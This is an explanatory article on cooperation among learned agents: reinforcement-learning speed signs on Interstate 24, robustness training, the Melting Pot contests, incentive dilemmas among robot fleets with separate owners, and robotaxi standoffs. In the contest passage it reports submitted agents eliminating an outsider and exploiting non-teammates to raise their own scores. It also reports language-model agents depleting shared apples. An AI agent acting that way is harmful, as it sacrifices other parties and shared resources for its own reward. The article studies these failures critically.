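Since March 8, 2024, another learned system has set the speed limits shown on 67 overhead signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24, in both directions. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as the first of its kind in the field. It made about 34 million decisions in its first six months.

Unlike the cars, the sign controllers trained together. Eight of them learned a shared policy in a simulation of a seven-mile stretch, and the researchers then copied that policy to every sign. Each controller observes the speed and density of nearby traffic and the limit chosen for the next sign down the road. Every 30 seconds, it chooses a limit from 30 to 70 miles per hour. Its reward has three parts: one penalises high limits in congested traffic, one encourages limits that fall gradually before a jam,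 and one favours high limits when the road is clear.

The signs set their speed limits in order, starting with the one farthest down the road. A rule outside the learned policy stops the limit from falling by more than 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next. If a sign at a jam shows 30, the one before it can show at most 40 and the one before that at most 50, so drivers approaching at 70 get several warnings. Other rules keep the posted limits close to actual traffic speeds and below the legal maximum.

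Where the legal maximum speed is 70, the learned policy's choice was used without correction about 98% of the time. Across all the signs, the share was lower, at 81% westbound and 87% eastbound, mainly because some stretches have lower maximums that the policy had not learned. Corrections were also more common during rush hour, when the decisions matter most.

Zhang and colleagues compared the learned policy with the rule-based system it replaced by running the older system on the same data without showing its limits to drivers. When traffic ahead was slower than 30 miles per hour, the learned policy had posted the correct warning 88.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the older system. Both gave false warnings less than 2% of the time. The learned policy reacted to unexpected jams in under a minute on average, while the older system took just over two minutes. The traffic centre's records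 lagged by more than nine minutes. Some of the centre's staff began using unusual speed limits as a sign that something had happened.

These are good results for warnings, but the effect on crashes is less certain. The signs began operating in June 2023, and the researchers compared crashes in the year before with crashes in the year after. They separated crashes where a sign was showing a reduced limit, or would have been, from the rest.

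| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced limit | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| Normal limit | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| All | 42.0 | 42.3 |

Zhang and colleagues report a 26% reduction in the crash rate, which appears to add the 14% fall in the first row to the 12% rise in the second. This assumes that crashes near reduced limits would also have risen by 12% without the system. On that assumption, the correct figure is about 24%. The total number of crashes hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%. Secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash, fell from 7.2 to 3.6 a month.

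Little of this can be credited to reinforcement learning, because the rule-based system controlled the signs for more than eight of the twelve months. The crash figures are therefore evidence about variable speed limits in general. The comparison of warnings is better evidence for the learned policy.

Unlike the automated cars, the signs also depend on some drivers choosing to obey the limits. In training, the researchers assumed that only 5% of drivers would deliberately do so. A driver who ignores a reduced limit can still free ride on others who slow down. But a driver who obeys also holds back the cars behind, much as an automated car does, so a few cooperative drivers can slow many who would not have chosen to cooperate.

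## What stands between these experiments and robots at work?

The cars on Interstate 24 ran fixed policies chosen by one consortium, with a human driver at each wheel. Robots at work may have none of these advantages. Their parts wear out, they meet machines that trained elsewhere, and they can't see what those machines gain or lose. Their owners can also replace a policy that benefits others too much at the owner's expense. Researchers have studied the first three problems mostly in simulation, with one set of tests in a physical model city. The concern about rival owners rests on reasoning about payoffs, although robotaxis from competing companies have already blocked one another on public streets.

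### When the machine differs from the simulation

A robot trained in simulation learns how much it loses by giving way in that simulation. Suppose a robot loses 2 points in time and battery by backing out of a corridor, and this saves its partner 5. If the robot keeps a share s = 0.6 of its own reward and receives 0.4 of its partner's, backing out is worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8 to it, so it learns to back out. If worn motors raise the loss to 4 points, backing out is worth −0.4. A robot that is still learning will then stop backing out, although the pair would still gain a point each time. A robot with a fixed policy will keep backing out, and its owner will bear twice the loss the designer expected.

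Delay can also change which robot gives way. If a robot drives at 1.5 metres per second and its position data is 0.4 seconds old, it is 60 centimetres from its recorded position. It needs a wider safety margin than a partner with fresh data, so it will probably be the one that stops. In the test with eight robots in a maze, a central program handled this problem by holding back each move until it was safe.

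Engineers often prepare a policy by adding random errors, called noise, to its observations, commands or both during training. In adversarial training, a second learner chooses the errors. The second learner's reward is the negative of the first's, so it learns to add the errors that reduce the first learner's reward the most.

Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, compared the two methods in the University of Delaware's 1:25 scale model city. Two groups of small cars approached a roundabout, one from the north and one from the west. A learned policy controlled the first car in each group, and the others followed a standard model of human driving. The reward depended on the speed of every car, so it worked like a team reward. In all the tests, the policy slowed the western group to let the northern group through, so the western cars sacrificed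 their own speed to cooperate.

| Training | Errors added to | Average travel time | Crashes | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned policy | – | 23.6 s | 0 | 47 |
| Learned, no errors | – | 22.8 s | 0 | 32 |
| Random noise | Observations | 23.0 s | 0 | 18 |
| Random noise | Commands | 23.1 s | 0 | 37 |
| Random noise | Both | 25.8 s | 0 | 26 |
| Adversary | Observations | 21.4 s | 10 | 26 |
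| Adversary | Commands | 22.1 s | 0 | 23 |
| Adversary | Both | 22.1 s | 0 | 29 |

Noise changed how much the western group sacrificed. With random errors in both observations and commands, its leader slowed down so much that the average trip took longer than with no learned policy. None of the policies trained with random noise beat the one trained without it. The fastest policy was also the only one that crashed, so anyone choosing by travel time alone would have picked the most dangerous controller.

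The results favour adversarial training, but the comparison was uneven because the random errors in commands had a standard deviation of 0.5, while the adversary could change a command by at most 0.1. Some of adversarial training's advantage may come from adding smaller errors. Each row also describes a single trained policy, so differences of a few tenths of a second mean little.

### Adapting after deployment

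A robot can also learn about its surroundings once it is at work. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) train a policy in many simulated environments that respond differently to the same actions. A neural network condenses the robot's recent experience into a short description of its current environment, which the policy uses to choose actions.

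They prove that a policy without such a description can face a loss that training cannot remove. Suppose backing out is better by 4 points when a robot's wheels are new, driving on is better by 4 points when they are worn, and the robot's observations are the same in both cases. A policy that backs out with probability p loses 4(1 − p) points on new wheels and 4p on worn ones. For any p, at least one of these losses is 2 or more.

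The description becomes more precise with experience. If the uncertainty after a single step is 1, the method's formula puts it at 1/√N after N similar steps, or 0.2 after 25. The formula treats each step as independent evidence, but successive steps on the same stretch of floor provide much the same information, so the real uncertainty will probably fall more slowly.

Han and Feng also adjust how cautious the robot is. Their networks estimate the whole range of possible rewards and costs, not only the averages, so the robot can act cautiously while its description is poor and take more risk as the description improves. They designed this for a single learner, but when several robots share a space, being cautious often means giving way. A new robot might therefore yield to those already at work and become pushier with experience, regardless of whose task was more urgent.

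The shared environment can change too. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) simulated players that harvest apples from a shared tree and face disruptions. They scored each run on how well the group withstood and recovered from a disruption, then learned a reward function that gives higher totals to better-scoring runs.

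The score is the harmonic mean of measures of consumption, remaining apples, inequality and time between meals, so a single poor result lowers it sharply. If three measures are 1 and the fourth is 0.25, the harmonic mean is 0.57, while the ordinary average is 0.81. Adding the learned reward to the individual reward made the players less likely to exhaust the apples. The main experiments had only two players and 16 apples, and the researchers had to choose which measures of collective benefit to include.

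### Can a trained policy cooperate with strangers?

Robots that train together can develop habits that outsiders don't share. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a test for this problem. Researchers train a group of players in a game, then mix some of them with bots that trained separately and record the average return of the players under test. In the game Cleanup, for example, one bot cleans only while others are cleaning.

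In some tests, the trained players are in the majority and must keep cooperating when strangers arrive. In others, they are in the minority and must adapt to unfamiliar habits. These tests expose teams that rely on fixed roles. Suppose a team of seven has two players that always clean and five that only eat. A test that picks two of them at random gets two eaters and no cleaner 48% of the time (5/7 × 4/6).

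*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition with four games, including Cleanup and a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the final, 23 teams faced 51 combinations of game and partners that they had not seen. Eight teams scored higher than the best earlier method.

The winning entry followed handwritten rules rather than learning. Its developers wrote separate rules for each game, including rules for telling teammates from outsiders. High-scoring entries, especially those with handwritten rules, often left the outsiders with low returns. In one recorded game, two submitted players eliminated the only outsider and then shared the territory. The contest encouraged this by counting only the submitted players' returns. Trivedi and colleagues suggest also measuring what happens to the outsiders.

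Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results in *Beyond the high score* and found that the top entries tended to do best where the game did not require particular cooperative skills. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocating or following conventions. The evidence for individual skills is limited because some skills mattered in only a few tests. The researchers also used only seven of the 16 labels describing what each test required, after dropping duplicates and any label that was not associated with lower scores.

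More recent scores in these games are higher, but they come from learning curves, which are better evidence of how well players learn a game than of how they treat strangers. In *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026), a new method scores 100% in Cleanup, compared with 86.2% for MAPPO, a widely used method, and 84.4% for independent learners. In all three games shown, the new method's best version scores 100% and the weakest method scores 0%, so the scale probably runs from the worst method to the best, and 100% doesn't mean that Cleanup is solved.

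Newer tests of cooperation with strangers often use language models, which choose actions by reasoning in words. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) presents a contest for language-model agents that succeeds the Melting Pot contest. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, tested eight recent models in versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. The models often earned more as they discovered the rules, but in Cleanup fewer and fewer agents cleaned, and in Harvest every team eventually used up the apples.

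The researchers also put five different models in one group. In Cleanup, one cooperative agent kept the river clean enough for everyone, to its own disadvantage. In Harvest, it could not save the apples because the others could pick whatever it left. In a mixed fleet, a single cooperative robot might clear a blocked aisle for everyone but be unable to stop the others from overusing a charger.

### What must a robot be told?

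Robots need one another's rewards only while they are learning (see the third section), but an owner needs those rewards afterward to check whether cooperation still benefits everyone.

| Information | Can a robot get it by itself? | What uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own travel time, energy use and deliveries | Yes | Individual rewards |
| Positions of nearby robots | Yes, while they are in view | Avoiding collisions and estimating delays to others |
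| Position and next action of a hidden robot | Only as an estimate | Working with an unfamiliar partner |
| Another robot's destination | Sometimes, from its movements | Choosing who gives way |
| Another robot's reward | No, someone has to report it | Team, weighted and fairness rewards |
| Whether an action counts as cooperation | Only if the robots share a rule | Fines, reputations and contracts |

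Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, address the problem in the third row. Their method, PIP, trains an agent to estimate where a hidden partner is and what it will do next. During training, the agent checks its estimates against records of what the partner did. After training, it relies on its own observations.

The method relies partly on how far the partner could have moved since it disappeared. On an open grid, a partner that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps and any of 221 after ten, so the agent also has to learn which places and actions are likely.

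In a simulated two-player game, the researchers tested PIP with 12 unfamiliar partners. It scored 249 in an open layout and 126 in a ring, compared with 166 and 77 for the next best method. In a third layout, its lead was too small to be meaningful (25.4 against 24.0). Both players received the same reward, so the partner gained nothing by misleading or exploiting the agent.

Rewards are harder to estimate than positions. In Demir and colleagues' method, players exchange information only with those they can see. It did about as well in simulation as a version with access to everyone's rewards. But each player still had to report how well it was doing, so limiting the exchange to nearby players reduces communication without reducing the need to trust those reports.

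### Who can defect once the policy is fixed?

A reward shapes a policy only during training. Afterward, a robot that has learned to give way will keep doing so even if it always loses out. It can still respond to what other robots do, but a larger reward for pushing ahead no longer changes its behavior.

If one company owns every robot, it can resolve the social dilemma during training. It chooses a reward that gives good results for the whole fleet, tests the resulting policy and installs it on every robot. It may still need to update the policy when the robots or their work change, but no individual robot can switch to a more selfish policy.

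With separate owners, the dilemma moves from the robots to the companies. The polite and pushy policies from the corridor example in the first section show how. Two polite robots average 8.5 each. A pushy robot earns 10 from a polite one, which gets 5, and two pushy robots get nothing. If a share x of the robots on a street are polite, the average rewards are:

- for a polite robot, 8.5x + 5(1 − x) = 5 + 3.5x;
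- for a pushy robot, 10x.

A pushy robot earns a higher reward than a polite one when more than about 77% of the robots are polite. If every robot starts out polite, an owner with a few robots can gain by retraining them to push ahead or by buying pushier ones. Other owners can do the same until about 23% of the robots are pushy. By then, the average reward has fallen from 8.5 to 7.7, even though no robot has learned anything at work.

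A large operator has less reason to make this change, because its robots often meet one another. Suppose a fraction f of their encounters are with robots from the same fleet, and all robots outside it are polite. Making the whole fleet pushy earns an average of 10(1 − f), which is more than 8.5 only if f is below 0.15. Above that fraction, the operator would lose by making the change.

This shared interest disappears if robots can recognise their own fleet. Robots that are polite to one another but pushy to outsiders earn 8.5f + 10(1 − f), which is more than 8.5 whenever they meet any outsiders. The winning entry in the Melting Pot contest already distinguished teammates from outsiders, and robotaxis from different companies are often easy to tell apart.

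Other owners could threaten to retaliate, for example with a fixed policy of not yielding to a company whose robots never yield. But a polite robot earns 5 if it yields to a pushy one and nothing if it refuses, so retaliation works only if the retaliating owner can bear that loss for longer than the rival can.

A contract could instead remove the incentive to push ahead of a polite robot. Pushing ahead gains 1.5, so an average penalty above 1.5 per encounter would leave the robot that pushes ahead worse off. Demir and colleagues describe earlier simulations of such contracts, in which agents exchange rewards depending on whether their actions count as cooperation under agreed terms. They point out that deciding which actions count often requires a central system.

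One encounter would rarely be enough evidence for a charge, because a polite robot in this example goes first half the time. It would have a 1 in 32 chance of going first five times in a row, and about a 1 in a million chance of going first 20 times in a row. Companies would have to combine records from many encounters, which is easier for a few firms that share a warehouse than for every vehicle in a city.

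Technical standards could give robots a common way to signal who is going first. This would reduce misunderstandings, but a company's robots could signal correctly and still never give way. A standard could also require companies to test how their robots treat outsiders. Such a test is more useful when policies are fixed, because the robots then work with the same policy that was tested. Each update would need another test, and the contest shows that developers can do well on a test without building agents that cooperate well.

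Traffic rules may be more practical among strangers because they can depend on visible facts. For example, a rule might require the vehicle nearer to a passing place to reverse. Cameras can record whether it did, and nobody needs to know either vehicle's reward. Such a rule would settle which vehicle reverses and remove the incentive to push ahead, as long as the authorities enforce it and vehicles can handle exceptions.

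### Standoffs and blockages among robotaxis

The clearest recent reports of working robots blocking one another come from robotaxis, though a jam in a private warehouse is less likely to make the news. Several of the blockages involved only cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which had a strong incentive to keep them all moving.

*Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes how 23 Waymos got stuck in San Francisco in November 2026 behind a van that had apparently stopped in their lane. A double solid line kept them from passing. They needed a safe exception to the rule against crossing the line, or a different route for the cars farther back. This was not a social dilemma, because none of the cars gained by holding up the others.

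Another traffic blockage, in San Francisco over the Fourth of July, happened because Waymos ran out of charge, as Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. They had drained their batteries while idling in holiday gridlock, as Trock (2026) explains in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. The cars did not have conflicting interests, but their operator and other road users may have. Keeping more charge in reserve could mean fewer trips for the company, while a stranded car delays everyone behind it. The blockage alone doesn't show that Waymo knowingly risked such delays to run more trips.

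Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes two Waymos that stayed at an intersection for 50 minutes, until a driver stuck behind them called the police. A fault or a failure to coordinate could explain this, but nothing suggests that either car was gaining at the other's expense.

In November 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, turned into the wrong lane and left a Tesla Cybercab stuck between two Waymos, according to *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026). This was one of two incidents in the city involving competing companies. After the driving error, the cars mainly needed a joint plan for getting out, so the standoff looks more like a coordination failure than a social dilemma.

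The other case, in October, is harder to classify. A Waymo, a Cybercab and a car from Amazon's Zoox met on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. The Chinese news report *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (快科技, 2026) relies on a video and the account of the person who filmed it. The Waymo kept edging forward, while the Cybercab repeatedly backed up and advanced without clearing the way. The report blames the companies' separate driving systems, which it says cannot negotiate who goes first. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) adds that robotaxis trained to handle human drivers must now also deal with one another.

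The Cybercab's attempts to reverse suggest a coordination failure, because it seems to have been trying to give way. But one car had to lose time by backing out, and the Waymo didn't do so, which fits the game of Chicken. One video isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Records of many such meetings could show whether one company's cars usually get through first while the others lose time. If they do, the companies face a social dilemma. If the order varies and every car loses time, a common signal or a rule about who reverses might be enough.
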